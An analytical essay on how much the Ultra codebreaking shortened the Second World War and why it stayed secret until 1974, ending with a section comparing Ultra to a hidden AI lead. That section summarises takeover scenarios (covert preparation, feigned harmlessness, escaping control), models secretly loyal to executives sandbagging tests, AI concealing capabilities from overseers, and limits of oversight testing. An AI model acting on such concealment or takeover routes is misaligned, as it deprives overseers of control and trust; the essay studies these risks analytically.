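Deutsch thought Rommel's resources were so overstrained that he would hardly have reached the Nile delta or Suez even if the British had lacked Ultra. This argument would be circular if Ultra had caused the shortages, and in 1993 Hinsley said that Ultra had kept Rommel out chiefly by cutting off his supplies. But Hinsley's 1992 lecture suggests otherwise for July 1942. German aircraft and U-boats had neutralized Malta, the British base nearest the supply route, and the shipping decrypts were of little use until the British had resupplied the island. In July, Ultra mainly helped Auchinleck by telling him what Rommel's formations were doing. Rommel's shortages that month therefore support Deutsch's argument.

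The attacks on shipping had their greatest effect a little later. In the second half of August the British sank 33 percent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 percent of the fuel, and he abandoned his next offensive, at Alam Halfa, after two days. In October, when the battle of Alamein began, they sank 45 percent of the cargo. These percentages reflect the combined effect of the decrypts and the forces at Malta. Bletchley had been reading the Italian shipping cipher since the summer of 1941, but during the first half of 1942 the British had too few forces at Malta to attack the ships they knew about.

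Hinsley could have strengthened this part of his case by noting that, without Ultra, the British would have had no decrypts to warn them that Germany was reading the American attaché's messages from Cairo. Rommel might then have kept his best source. Egypt would have been in serious danger, but its loss would have been less certain than Hinsley suggests.

### The ships that the U-boats did not sink

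Once Bletchley was reading naval Enigma in 1941, the shipping sunk by U-boats each month fell from 282,000 tons to an average of 120,000 in the second half of the year, and to 62,000 in November. Hinsley reports a calculation that steering convoys around the U-boats saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

The allowance matters a good deal. The fall in monthly sinkings accounts for

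(282,000 − 120,000) × 6 = 972,000 tons,

so roughly a third of the 1.5 million consists of ships that a larger U-boat fleet would have sunk if it had kept up its earlier success. In 1993 Hinsley credited Ultra with the same 1.5 million tons in only the last four months of the year. That would mean that without Ultra the U-boats would have sunk nearly 500,000 tons a month. The Allies lost little more than that in the summer of 1942, when Dönitz had more boats and many of his targets sailed alone. The six-month version is easier to believe.

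Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean during those months. Hinsley counts this as another effect of Ultra, because Germany sent them to protect the supply route that the British were attacking with the help of decrypts. Even so, some of the decline came from having fewer U-boats in the Atlantic rather than from better convoy routes.

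The 1.5 million tons of shipping saved in 1941 does not by itself come close to explaining a two-year delay to an invasion. By 1943 Allied shipyards were launching more than a million tons a month, enough to replace that tonnage in about six weeks. That figure understates the harm, because the Allies would have had to do without the ships in 1942, when they badly needed them, and each lost ship also took its cargo and often many of its crew. Hinsley puts most weight on the time that Britain gained to build up its reserves and its defences against submarines.

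He therefore relies heavily on the second defeat of the U-boats, in 1943. In his Cambridge talk he attributed the fall in sinkings between March and May to the return of Ultra. In his London lecture he was more careful, giving Ultra sole credit for evasive routing but calling it only one cause of the Allied offensive that drove the U-boats from the North Atlantic, alongside long-range aircraft, better radar and other new equipment. From the end of March the number of ships sunk in convoy fell by two-thirds, and by the last four months of the year total losses were less than a sixth of the March level.

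The Allies would have had most of this equipment without Ultra. They would have used it less efficiently and lost more ships, but Hinsley himself writes that shipbuilding and the destruction of U-boats would eventually have decided the matter in their favour. He thought this would have happened too late for an invasion in 1944. Even a few months' delay would have pushed the invasion to the following spring, because the Allies needed reasonable weather in the Channel.

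### Could the Allies have landed in Normandy without Ultra?

The invasion planners thought they needed command of the sea, command of the air, and some assurance that Germany could not bring up enough good divisions, especially armoured ones, to destroy the landing force. In mid-1943 they set limits on how many German divisions the plan could cope with. Ultra became their best way to check whether the Germans were within those limits.

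The Allies were wrong about only two of the 58 German divisions in the west in ways that affected the fighting. Hinsley uses the trouble those two caused, at Caen and on the beaches, to suggest what would have happened if the Allies had made many more mistakes. Decrypts showing German reinforcements going to Normandy in May also arrived in time for the Allies to change their plans for Utah beach.

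Ultra helped again once the troops were ashore. On 10 June decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters of Panzer Group West, which controlled the German armoured forces, and Allied aircraft destroyed it that day. Hinsley believes this ended German hopes of a concentrated attack to split the Allied bridgehead. Two days later, a warning from decrypts enabled the Americans to repel a counter-attack near Carentan. Decrypts also let the Allies follow more closely whether their deception about a second landing was working.

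But the planners had other sources, and evidence from these made them double the length of the invasion front in January 1944, before they had learned much from Ultra about German troops in France. In the first 48 hours of the landings, they had no Ultra about the German army. Without Ultra, they would have landed with less confidence and probably more mistakes, and might have postponed the operation. Hinsley goes further, concluding that without Ultra the operation "would have been impracticable – or would have failed".

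His next step is more doubtful. He argues that an invasion in 1945 would have been even harder and the Allies would have had to wait until 1946, because Germany would have finished its coastal defences, been bombarding Britain with V-weapons, and had jet aircraft and much better U-boats. In 1978 Deutsch similarly called victory in the spring of 1945 "unthinkable" without Ultra. But the Allies would also have had another year to bomb German factories and bring over American troops. Alan Turing's nephew Dermot Turing, interviewed in History Answers' *What if the Allies Hadn’t Cracked the Enigma Code*, accepts the figure of two years but stresses the overwhelming strength of the American war machine. The second year of delay therefore depends on a guess about which side would have gained more from waiting.

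### The Red Army and the atomic bomb

A later invasion of France would not necessarily have delayed Germany's surrender. By June 1944 the Red Army had been fighting most of the German army for three years and had recovered most Soviet territory. In *The Secret War*, a Lobster review of a book by Max Hastings, the historian Bernard Porter says that Britain would certainly have lost without the Soviet Union's greater force and sacrifice. If the Soviets could have reached Berlin alone in 1945 or 1946, the date of the landings in France would have affected who occupied western Europe more than how long the war lasted.

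But the Red Army would also have had a harder fight. With no front in France, Germany could have sent some of its 58 western divisions east, though the threat of a landing would have kept many where they were. Deutsch wondered whether Stalin might have made a separate peace. Hinsley asked whether the Soviets would have defeated Germany, Germany would have defeated the Soviets, or neither could have won, and he thought historians could not answer. Without an answer, nobody can conclude that delaying the invasion by two years would have made the war two years longer.

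The atomic bomb is an even more serious difficulty. The United States dropped the first one on Japan on 6 August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. If Germany had still been fighting in August without Ultra, and atomic bombs had forced it to surrender by the end of the year, then Ultra shortened the war in Europe by less than eight months, however long the Allies would have delayed the invasion without it.

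When someone in Cambridge asked Hinsley about the atomic bomb, he replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take it into account, but he conceded that the chances of its use on Germany would have been "quite high". He also thought it would have been easier to justify there than in Japan, which was already close to defeat. Leaving the bomb out is hard to defend, because the Americans had begun work on it for reasons unrelated to Ultra, and Hinsley did include the German jets and submarines due in the same year. A better reason for caution about the bomb's effect is that the United States had very few bombs in 1945, and Hitler had gone on fighting after conventional bombing had wrecked most of Germany's large cities.

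Without codebreaking, the war would have lasted two years longer only if the Allies had missed their chance to invade in 1944, they had missed it again in 1945, and neither the Red Army nor the atomic bomb could have ended the war first. Even if a historian thinks each of these three conditions is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Hinsley's conclusion can therefore be less likely than not even if each step in his argument is reasonable.

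### Ferris and the case for several months

The BBC quotes Ferris, whose book *Behind the Enigma* came out in 2020, as saying that "intelligence never wins a war on its own". He told CNN, in an interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, that Bletchley had probably made victory easier and brought it several months sooner, and that claiming more was "unrealistic". GCHQ gave him wide access to its files but put some limits on what he could see and publish. Hastings also doubts the two-year claim and insists that intelligence was worth nothing until armies, navies and air forces acted on it. Bletchley Park's own research historian, David Kenyon, disputes the figure on the podcast History Rage.

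Hinsley agreed that Ultra could not have won the war alone, but it could still have saved years in combination with ships and aircraft. A stronger objection to such a large estimate is that the Allies would have used their forces differently if they had known less. They would have noticed the heavier losses and responded, for instance by moving long-range bombers to convoy protection earlier. Hinsley allowed that they might have taken resources from the Pacific.

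The Allies did adapt in this way during the blackout of 1942. Deutsch points out that in the second half of that year, losses in the Atlantic forced Eisenhower to divert American bombers from Germany to the U-boat bases on the French coast. This shows that the Allies could respond without Ultra, but had to take resources from other campaigns to do so.

Several months therefore seems a better estimate for the war in Europe than two years, mainly because of the atomic bomb and the Red Army. A year is still possible. Ferris did not explain in these interviews how he reached his figure, so it is no more exact than Hinsley's.

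### What evidence could test the estimate?

Deutsch proposed looking at what went wrong whenever Ultra failed. The blackout of 1942 is the obvious case, but comparing monthly losses before and after it cannot separate the effect of losing Ultra from the effects of the growing U-boat fleet or the weather. A historian could do better by comparing individual convoys, establishing for each one when the relevant decrypts arrived, how many U-boats were near its route, and whether the Admiralty diverted it.

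Rohwer (1979), in *Der Einfluss der alliierten Funkaufklärung auf den Verlauf des Zweiten Weltkrieges*, reported that the British archives had already released 572 volumes containing nearly 420,000 messages based on decrypts, and expected the total to more than double. He also warned that decrypts were very seldom the only source, so historians must check what commanders already knew from elsewhere.

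| Step in Hinsley's argument | Main doubt | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rommel takes Egypt in 1942 | He may have been too weak in any case | German and Italian records of his fuel, lorries and tanks in July |
| U-boats delay the invasion past 1944 | Shipbuilding, aircraft and radar | Convoys with and without timely decrypts, and Allied shipping plans for 1943 and 1944 |
| The landings fail without Ultra | Other sources gave much of the picture | Estimates of German divisions made without decrypts, compared with where the divisions were |
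| The Allies wait until 1946 | They would also have grown stronger | Production and training plans on both sides, but only in part |
| Nothing else ends the war first | The Red Army and the atomic bomb | None that could settle it |

Historians can investigate the first three steps through ordinary research. But the gap between estimates of several months and two years comes mostly from the last two steps, which historians are unlikely to settle even if more documents are released.

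### Submarines against Japanese shipping

Hinsley said in 1993 that he had left the Far East out of his estimate because historians had not yet done the necessary work. Any estimate for the Pacific would have to give heavy weight to the submarine war. Japan depended on ships for its oil and most of its raw materials, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost.

In his letters to Dewey in 1944, General Marshall attributed Japan's shipping losses largely to codebreaking. He was in a position to know, although he was also trying to persuade Dewey that the secret was worth keeping. The Americans knew from decrypts when Japanese convoys would sail and by what route, so they could tell their submarines where to wait. A submarine that had to search for targets could spend weeks without finding any. In the Atlantic, by contrast, the Allies used decrypts mainly to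 avoid the enemy.

Sinkings also rose for other reasons. Until autumn 1943, American torpedoes often ran too deep or failed to explode. As the navy fixed these faults, it also sent out more submarines. Japan was slow to organize convoys and had too few escorts for them. To isolate the effect of the decrypts, a historian could compare submarines that received a convoy's route with others that patrolled the same waters without that information, before and after the navy fixed the torpedoes.

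Even if codebreaking led to many more sinkings, it would be hard to estimate how many months they took off the war. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had declared war. The submarines had helped to isolate the islands from which the bombers flew. But the Americans took those islands in the summer of 1944, about a year before the first bomb was ready, so they could have taken them some months later without delaying its use.

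## Why did Ultra stay secret until 1974, and what did disclosure change?

For nearly thirty years, historians explained the Allied victory without knowing that Britain had read Enigma. In July 1945, British intelligence chiefs decided to keep Ultra secret permanently, though they doubted they could do so for even a few years. The secret lasted until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had organized the delivery of Ultra to wartime commanders, published *The Ultra Secret* and the government chose not to stop him.

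### The reasons given in 1945

*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) traces the secrecy policy through British government files. In the summer of 1944, as the Axis armies retreated, their records began to turn up in abandoned embassies and headquarters. British officials realized that anyone who compared German decisions with Allied ones would notice that the Allies had reacted faster than any spy could have reported.

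GCHQ, as the codebreaking organization was now called, wanted to keep Ultra secret because it expected to need the same methods against future enemies. It also feared that the Germans would say they were "not well and fairly beaten" if they learned that the Allies had read Hitler's messages. After 1918 many Germans had blamed their defeat on betrayal, and the early fascist parties had exploited this myth. On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the heads of British intelligence met, warned the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of the source "should NEVER be disclosed".

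The fear that disclosure would feed a new German myth about the defeat made sense in 1945 but much less by the 1960s, when West Germany was an ally. The argument that disclosure would warn future enemies lasted longer, but Soviet intelligence already knew about Ultra from its agents in Britain. Secrecy could then only stop other governments from improving their ciphers.

### Did Britain hand out Enigma machines?

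Aldrich reports a suggestion that poorer countries, especially in Africa, were still using Enigma and similar machines for diplomatic messages after the war, and that Britain and the United States were reading those messages. By the 1970s the machines were wearing out and being replaced, so the secret was losing its value. Aldrich's account supports only part of a popular story, which holds that Britain gave captured Enigma machines to other countries after the war so that it could read their messages.

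Aldrich calls the machines "pre-owned" but does not say who supplied them. A government could have acquired one without Britain's help, since commercial Enigmas had been on sale before the war and the German forces had owned many thousands more. Britain had the same reason to keep quiet wherever the machines came from. It is therefore plausible that Britain read messages enciphered on old Enigmas, but the claim that it distributed the machines as a trap is unproven.

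### How officials kept the secret

A committee of Britain's signals intelligence board concluded in 1945 that locking up the files would not be enough to keep Ultra secret, because the public would soon demand a detailed history of the war. It proposed telling the official historians about Ultra and ordering them not to reveal it. Another body would check their books and the memoirs of senior figures. By November 1947 naval intelligence was screening the official naval histories, as part of a programme that Aldrich calls "the last deception operation of the Second World War".

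According to Campbell, most of the official historians never learned the secret. Stephen Roskill, a naval historian who knew about it, reportedly protested at the restrictions but obeyed them. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, who probably knew too, came close to giving a public warning. Ten years after the war, he wrote that governments offer historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and insist that the last drawer contains nothing important.

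Churchill knew to leave Ultra out of his war memoirs, but he wanted to print his telegrams to Stalin and Roosevelt. GCHQ worried that the Russians could use the exact wording as a crib to break other British messages sent in the same cipher. The head of MI6 explained this to him over dinner in June 1948, and Churchill was "not impressed" but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

The Official Secrets Act was a weak threat against prominent people. In 1950 Duff Cooper, one of Churchill's wartime ministers, published a novel closely based on Operation Mincemeat, in which the British had let a corpse carrying false invasion plans drift ashore in Spain. Nobody prosecuted him. Ewen Montagu, the naval intelligence officer who had run the operation, was furious, because officials had forbidden him to write about it and ordered him to deny everything to reporters. He pressed them to either prosecute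 Cooper or let him publish his own account, and in 1951 they agreed to let him publish. His book, *The Man Who Never Was*, described the operation as a wild one-off scheme and left out the decrypts that had shown the Germans were deceived.

Less prominent veterans mostly kept quiet. Bill Tutte, who had worked out the structure of the Tunny cipher machine, said nothing about it until the 1990s, according to *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (Brassard, 2016). He may have felt legally bound, since the official files on wartime codebreaking methods were still closed in 1988. But other veterans had been publishing their memories for years, so habit and personal loyalty probably mattered too.

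### Why Magic came out first

The American government could not keep Magic secret, because nobody could settle the political quarrel over Pearl Harbor without discussing the Japanese decrypts. The congressional hearings of 1945 and 1946 covered the breaking of Japan's diplomatic ciphers at length and revealed some of the wartime work on military codes. Newspapers and magazines soon described the part codebreaking had played at Midway and in the killing of Yamamoto. No similar quarrel in Britain forced the government to explain what it had learned from Enigma.

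British officials were dismayed, because a historian who read about the Japanese ciphers would surely ask about the German ones. The hearings also made public General Marshall's 1944 letter to Governor Dewey, which mentioned that the Allies were solving German codes as well as Japanese ones. But the letter did not name Enigma or indicate the scale of the work, and most readers were looking for evidence about Pearl Harbor.

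### The books of 1967 to 1974

Several later publications revealed parts of the secret without attracting much notice.

| Year | Publication | What a careful reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | A book in Polish by the historian Władysław Kozaczuk | Poland had broken Enigma before the war |
| 1972 | British war records opened to the public | Intelligence reports cited a "Most Secret Source" and "Boniface" |
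| 1972 | Masterman's *The Double-Cross System* | MI5 had a reliable way to check what the Germans believed |
| 1973 | Gustave Bertrand's book on Enigma, in French | French and Polish intelligence had worked together against the machine |

The security services threatened to prosecute Masterman over his book, so he arranged to publish it in the United States, beyond the reach of the Official Secrets Act. He also had influential friends, many of whom he had taught at Oxford. Alec Douglas-Home, then foreign secretary, later recalled that when MI5 and MI6 wanted him to send Masterman to prison, he said, "Lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England?" MI5 and MI6 had feared that one disclosure would lead to another, and Winterbotham's book appeared two years after Masterman's.

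Aldrich gives several reasons why the government did not oppose Winterbotham. Kim Philby, the Soviet agent who had worked in MI6, had published memoirs in 1968 that portrayed British intelligence as incompetent, and some officials welcomed a success story. They also expected someone else to reveal the secret soon. The journalist Anthony Cave Brown had been collecting the private papers of senior officers, and an official had warned in 1966 that he "needs to be watched like a hawk". Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies*, which covered Ultra at length, came out in 1975.

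Winterbotham had himself sworn new recruits to lifelong secrecy. He was not a codebreaker and had no access to official records. Besides giving a false account of Coventry, he mistook Japan's Purple machine for a version of Enigma and gave the Poles little credit. These errors did less harm than they might have, because historians soon had better evidence. The first Enigma decrypts became available when the new Public Record Office opened at Kew in October 1977, and the first volume of Hinsley's official history followed.

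By 1981, the decrypts had been in the Public Record Office for more than three years. Yet Aldrich (1995) reports in *British and American Policy on Intelligence Archives Never-Never Land and Wonderland* that before that year, official guidance to British government departments was still that secret intelligence papers never went there.

### What historians had to rewrite

Many early reviewers of Winterbotham's book announced that Ultra had won the war and that historians would have to rewrite the war's entire history. In 1988 Campbell reported that most scholars considered this an overreaction. Disclosure made historians reconsider why commanders had made their decisions and how much credit they deserved for them, though the record of ships sunk and ground gained or lost stayed the same.

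Earlier historians could see that an Atlantic convoy had changed course and missed a group of U-boats. Unless they knew about the decrypts, they had to credit direction finding, luck or the Admiralty's good judgement. The released files let historians check what the Admiralty had read, and when. The naval decrypts from June 1941 to January 1945 alone number about 324,000. Campbell thinks Ultra added more to naval history than to the history of the air war, partly because navies depend so heavily on radio.

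British officials had always thought historians were especially likely to discover the secret by studying the desert war, because Montgomery's responses to Rommel's moves were so well timed. In 1983 Correlli Barnett updated his 1960 book on the desert generals by adding a postscript to each chapter, based largely on Hinsley. He evidently thought most of his original narrative could stand. But a general who seems to have guessed his enemy's plan deserves less credit for insight if he had read part of it beforehand. Accounts of other campaigns changed less. In 1986 Shelford Bidwell and Dominick Graham published an acclaimed history of the fighting in Italy that mentioned Ultra no more than three times.

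Historians will never recover some of the evidence. Deutsch writes that the wartime staff periodically destroyed their charts of what the Germans knew about Allied forces. Campbell feared that officials had later destroyed Bletchley's card index on the German air force. He also pointed out that four writers of important early books on Ultra, including Montagu and the codebreaker Gordon Welchman, had died by 1988. If Winterbotham had waited another ten years, they would have left no public account.

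Secrecy also distorted the history of computing. The British smashed most of the ten Colossus machines after the war, and Brassard learned as a child that the first electronic computer was ENIAC, an American machine. He counts it as the eleventh, after the ten Colossus machines. That depends on the definition of a computer, because Colossus was built for codebreaking while ENIAC could handle many kinds of calculation. But Colossus was working well before ENIAC, and its designers went without public credit for decades. Secrecy also kept Clifford Cocks of GCHQ from receiving public credit when he invented an encryption method in 1973 that later became central to internet security. The method is called RSA, after the three academics who independently invented and published it.

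### How likely was 29 years of silence?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised a model of how long a large group can keep a secret. Each of N people has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and a single leak is enough to expose it. If N stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

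Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. In one, Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 agency staff knew of it and that the chance of exposure had reached one half by then. These assumptions give a p of about 4.09 in a million, the lowest of his three estimates and so the most favourable to secrecy.

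Deutsch puts the staff of Bletchley at 10,000, which makes the expression in square brackets about 0.040. Over the 29 years from 1945 to 1974, this adds up to 29 × 0.040, or about 1.16, so the chance that the secret would last that long is exp(−1.16), or 31 percent.

Grimes's original formula went wrong if the number of people changed. It applied the number still alive at the end to the whole period, so the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as its keepers died. Five weeks later, in *Correction* (2016), he replaced it with

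L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds),

which adds up the risk over time. The result for a constant number is unchanged. If Bletchley's staff were 25 years old on average in 1945 and died at the rates Grimes assumed, the chance of silence rises by only one or two percentage points.

The other assumptions matter much more.

| People who knew | Yearly chance that each reveals it | Chance of 29 years' silence |
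|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.09 in a million (PRISM) | 31 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.6 in a million (Tuskegee study, counted from 1932) | 47 percent |
| 10,000 | 245 in a million (FBI laboratory scandal) | Practically none |
| 30,000 | 4.09 in a million | 4 percent |
| 1,000 | 4.09 in a million | 89 percent |

The second row reflects an objection in Hagen (2022), *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials observed black men with syphilis without properly treating them, and deceived them about their illness. Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became available, but the deception lasted 40. Hagen also argues that Grimes overestimates how many people know a secret by counting an institution's entire staff. This applies to Bletchley, where many people handled only one small part of the work. If only 1,000 of them understood the whole, their silence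 needs no special explanation.

Hagen's most important objection is that a leak does not necessarily expose a secret. Ultra is a good example. Soviet agents had passed it to Moscow during the war, Marshall's letter alluding to it had been published, and Kozaczuk had described the Polish work seven years before Winterbotham's book. By Grimes's definition the secret had failed long before 1974, but the British public still did not know about Ultra.

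Leaks about Ultra and deception also made later ones easier, whereas the model assumes that leaks are independent. Cooper's novel helped Montagu to publish, and Masterman's success made it harder to stop Winterbotham. The veterans' motives also differed from those of Grimes's whistleblowers, who were exposing misconduct. People from Bletchley had nothing shameful to reveal, but they had other reasons to talk, including pride and sometimes money. *Life* magazine offered Montagu at least $2,500 for his story.

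The atomic bomb project had many leaks but kept its main secret from the public until August 1945. Its official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 on. Most of the disclosures seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the American South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium 235, but the investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

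The atomic bomb project stayed secret despite many leaks. Its official history attributes this mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers rather than to fear of punishment. The same feelings probably helped at Bletchley, but its staff had to stay silent for much longer because the British wanted Ultra kept secret even after the war, whereas the United States revealed the bomb's existence by using it.

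## What does the case suggest about a secret lead held by an AI?

Some researchers fear that a company, a government or an AI system could gain a large advantage over everyone else and hide it until nobody could resist. Ultra is an unusually well-documented example of a large secret lead. It partly supports this fear, because for years the British hid their codebreaking from an enemy that investigated several times whether its codes had been broken. But they could use the intelligence only because they already had ships, aircraft and armies.

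### Bostrom's covert preparation

The fear owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's reading group summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he thought the faster AI improved, the larger the leading project's advantage would be. In some historical cases, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

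*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, describes four stages by which an AI might take over. Researchers first build a system that can help to improve itself. The system then becomes the main source of its own improvement and quickly grows more capable. In the third stage, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies such risks, gives a similar account in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, in which a superintelligence would avoid alarming its developers until it was confident that a first strike would succeed.

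In Bostrom's account the AI needs secrecy only until it acts, so it would have to hide its preparations for an attack but would not need a cover story for the attack itself. The British had to protect their secret even while they were using it, because they needed the Germans to keep transmitting. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post, separates capabilities that still work after their owner reveals them, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones that rivals could neutralize if they knew about them. Ultra was covert in this sense, so Britain could never use it as a threat.

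### Who would hide the lead, and from whom?

A company or state could hide how capable its AI is from rivals, regulators and the public. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research organization, points out that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI began to speed up AI research, a few months could mean an enormous gap. Executives could keep the best systems for themselves, and could order a model that was secretly loyal to them to do badly on outside tests. When the report came out in April 2025, companies had no obligation to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to such secrecy in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people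 can.)

An AI system could also hide what it knows from its own overseers. Because they give it work and access, it would be more like a spy inside an organization than a foreign codebreaker. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) call such a system an insider, meaning a person or machine that misuses its access to betray an organization's trust. They caution that misleading answers from today's language models may come from statistical prediction rather than an intention to deceive. The comparison with Ultra requires only that the system knows or can do much more than its overseers think, whether or not it intends to deceive them.

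Laird's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* (2026) compares wartime codebreaking with today's competition in AI. It is mainly about how organizations combine people and machines, and does not discuss an AI that hides what it knows. Forethought does not use Ultra in its argument about hidden capabilities, and Martin and Mercer draw on experience with human insiders. The judgements in the table are inferences from the wartime record that do not appear in any of these works. "Easier" and "harder" are relative to Britain's position.

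| What kept Ultra secret and useful | A company or state hiding its AI | An AI hiding from its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The victim kept using the compromised system | Easier, because a general lead depends less on it | Easier if the AI helps to build its successor |
| Believable cover | Harder for the computers, easier for what they can do | Easier for a single failure, harder under repeated testing |
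| Few, disciplined people who knew | Easier once AI does most of the research | Harder while overseers can read its messages |
| Constant upkeep | Harder while rivals are improving quickly | Harder while people control its training |
| Force able to use the knowledge | As easy for a strong state, harder for a company | Harder, unless it can build, steal or borrow force |

### Replacing the compromised system

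A new wheel or codebook could stop Bletchley from reading German messages even when the Germans suspected nothing. A state that used AI to find secret flaws in a rival's computers would have the same weakness. But a company whose AI was much better at research would keep its lead until its rivals caught up, even if they changed every cipher and repaired every computer.

In one respect, overseers could replace a suspect AI more easily than Germany could replace Enigma. The German navy had to get new equipment and books to every ship, while a company can stop running a model on its own computers or return to an earlier version. But the company would lose the work the model was doing. Martin and Mercer describe organizations adopting AI partly because they fear missing out on the savings. The more an organization depends on a system, the more reason its managers have to prefer an innocent explanation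 for the system's odd behaviour.

A replacement might have the same problem. Forethought imagines a chief executive who tells his AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successor loyal to him too, and an army eventually buys the resulting systems. An AI with its own hidden aims might pass them on in a similar way, as if Bletchley had designed the fourth Enigma wheel for Dönitz.

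### Cover

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, assume nearly the opposite, that rivals can find out about a dangerous AI project. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to corrupt its training runs, hack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. This can deter a state only if its rivals would discover the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a huge American site in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite". They think a spy could get into most companies with only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program.

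The Germans knew that Britain had codebreakers but badly underestimated how much they could read. A rival could likewise use satellites to see how large a data centre is without learning how capable the AI inside it has become. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by proposing inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers. In 2014, Bostrom worried about small projects that would be hard to trace because their founders had kept them secret from the start. Forethought now expects that data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a data centre would be hard to hide, but a company could still conceal its best results behind an ordinary business.

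The company would also have to explain any unusual success. A reader commenting on Grace's summary imagined a hedge fund that secretly used a superhuman trading AI. Its competitors would notice the profits immediately, and an investigation would follow. The British faced the same problem when they sank one supply ship after another. The fund could attract less attention by using the AI mainly to avoid losses, as the Admiralty used decrypts to steer convoys around U-boats.

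An AI system that deceived its overseers would often have an innocent explanation available. Language models confidently make false statements, and when one fails a test, its overseers will usually assume that it could not do better. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a model acted on an illegal share tip and consistently hid the reason from its manager. In other experiments, researchers trained models to behave maliciously in secret, and some of the deception survived further training meant to remove it. These experiments are evidence that models can conceal things under conditions researchers arranged, but they do not establish how often models do so in ordinary use.

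However, overseers can test the suspect directly, which the German investigators could not do. They can run a model thousands of times, changing one detail of the situation each time. A German officer might have needed to see dozens of well-disguised attacks before the small clues added up, which could have taken months. Overseers could collect as many clues in an afternoon, but they would need to record them all and consider them together.

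They could still put too much trust in a weak test. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and their test exposes three in ten models that are. If the model passes, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7 percent.

Martin and Mercer warn that organizations often underestimate insiders because they treat a lack of evidence of insiders as proof that they have none. They expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, partly because an AI may have learned from every known insider case in its training data.

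### The people who know

Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace most of the researchers at an AI company, leaving only a few leaders with access to its best systems. Grimes's formula for how long groups keep secrets suggests that, at the highest leak rate he considered, ten people would have a 93 percent chance of staying silent for 29 years, while a staff as large as Bletchley's would have practically none. But the formula is crude, and AI companies still need many researchers who use their strongest models. Spies could also penetrate a very small group, and it took only a few Soviet agents to tell Moscow about Ultra.

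Copies of an AI cannot tell friends a secret or publish memoirs about it, but they may need to exchange messages to work together, and overseers could read those messages. Overseers would have less evidence if a single system learned something important in its ordinary work and waited to use it. Bletchley's listeners likewise left no evidence when they recorded German radio signals.

### Keeping the lead

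Bletchley needed a new key every day, whereas an AI company would need to stay ahead of rivals who were improving their own systems. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its lead is overwhelming.

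*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that early writers often imagined an AI becoming vastly more intelligent within hours or weeks. If today's language models continue to improve over months or years instead, several projects may advance together, and none may gain a decisive lead. This would reduce the danger of a monopoly, but it could encourage whoever is briefly ahead to act quickly. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such a lead has low persistence, so its owner has little reason to save it for a better occasion. According to the blog post, an actor who wants to dominate the world can also be expected to take the first workable opportunity.

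An AI that was hiding something from its overseers would depend on them for electricity, computers and training. Martin and Mercer warn that new training data may change a system's goals during an upgrade. Such a change could create a hidden danger, but it could also remove one before anyone suspected it, much as a routine change of codebook could stop Bletchley from reading messages. An AI would therefore find it hard to preserve a secret aim or ability while people controlled its training. If it gained control of its own training, it could maintain its lead more easily than the British could maintain theirs.

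### Could a large lead stay hidden for years?

Ultra is strong evidence that a secret lead could go undetected, since the Germans kept using Enigma despite correct warnings and several inquiries. People who oversee an AI could make the same mistake of finding a separate harmless explanation for each strange event.

Historians study Ultra partly because it succeeded. The Germans also had secret leads, in Cairo and on the convoy routes, but lost them sooner, largely because the Allies were reading German messages. A victim that can read the other side's communications is much more likely to discover the secret than one that can only study its own defeats.

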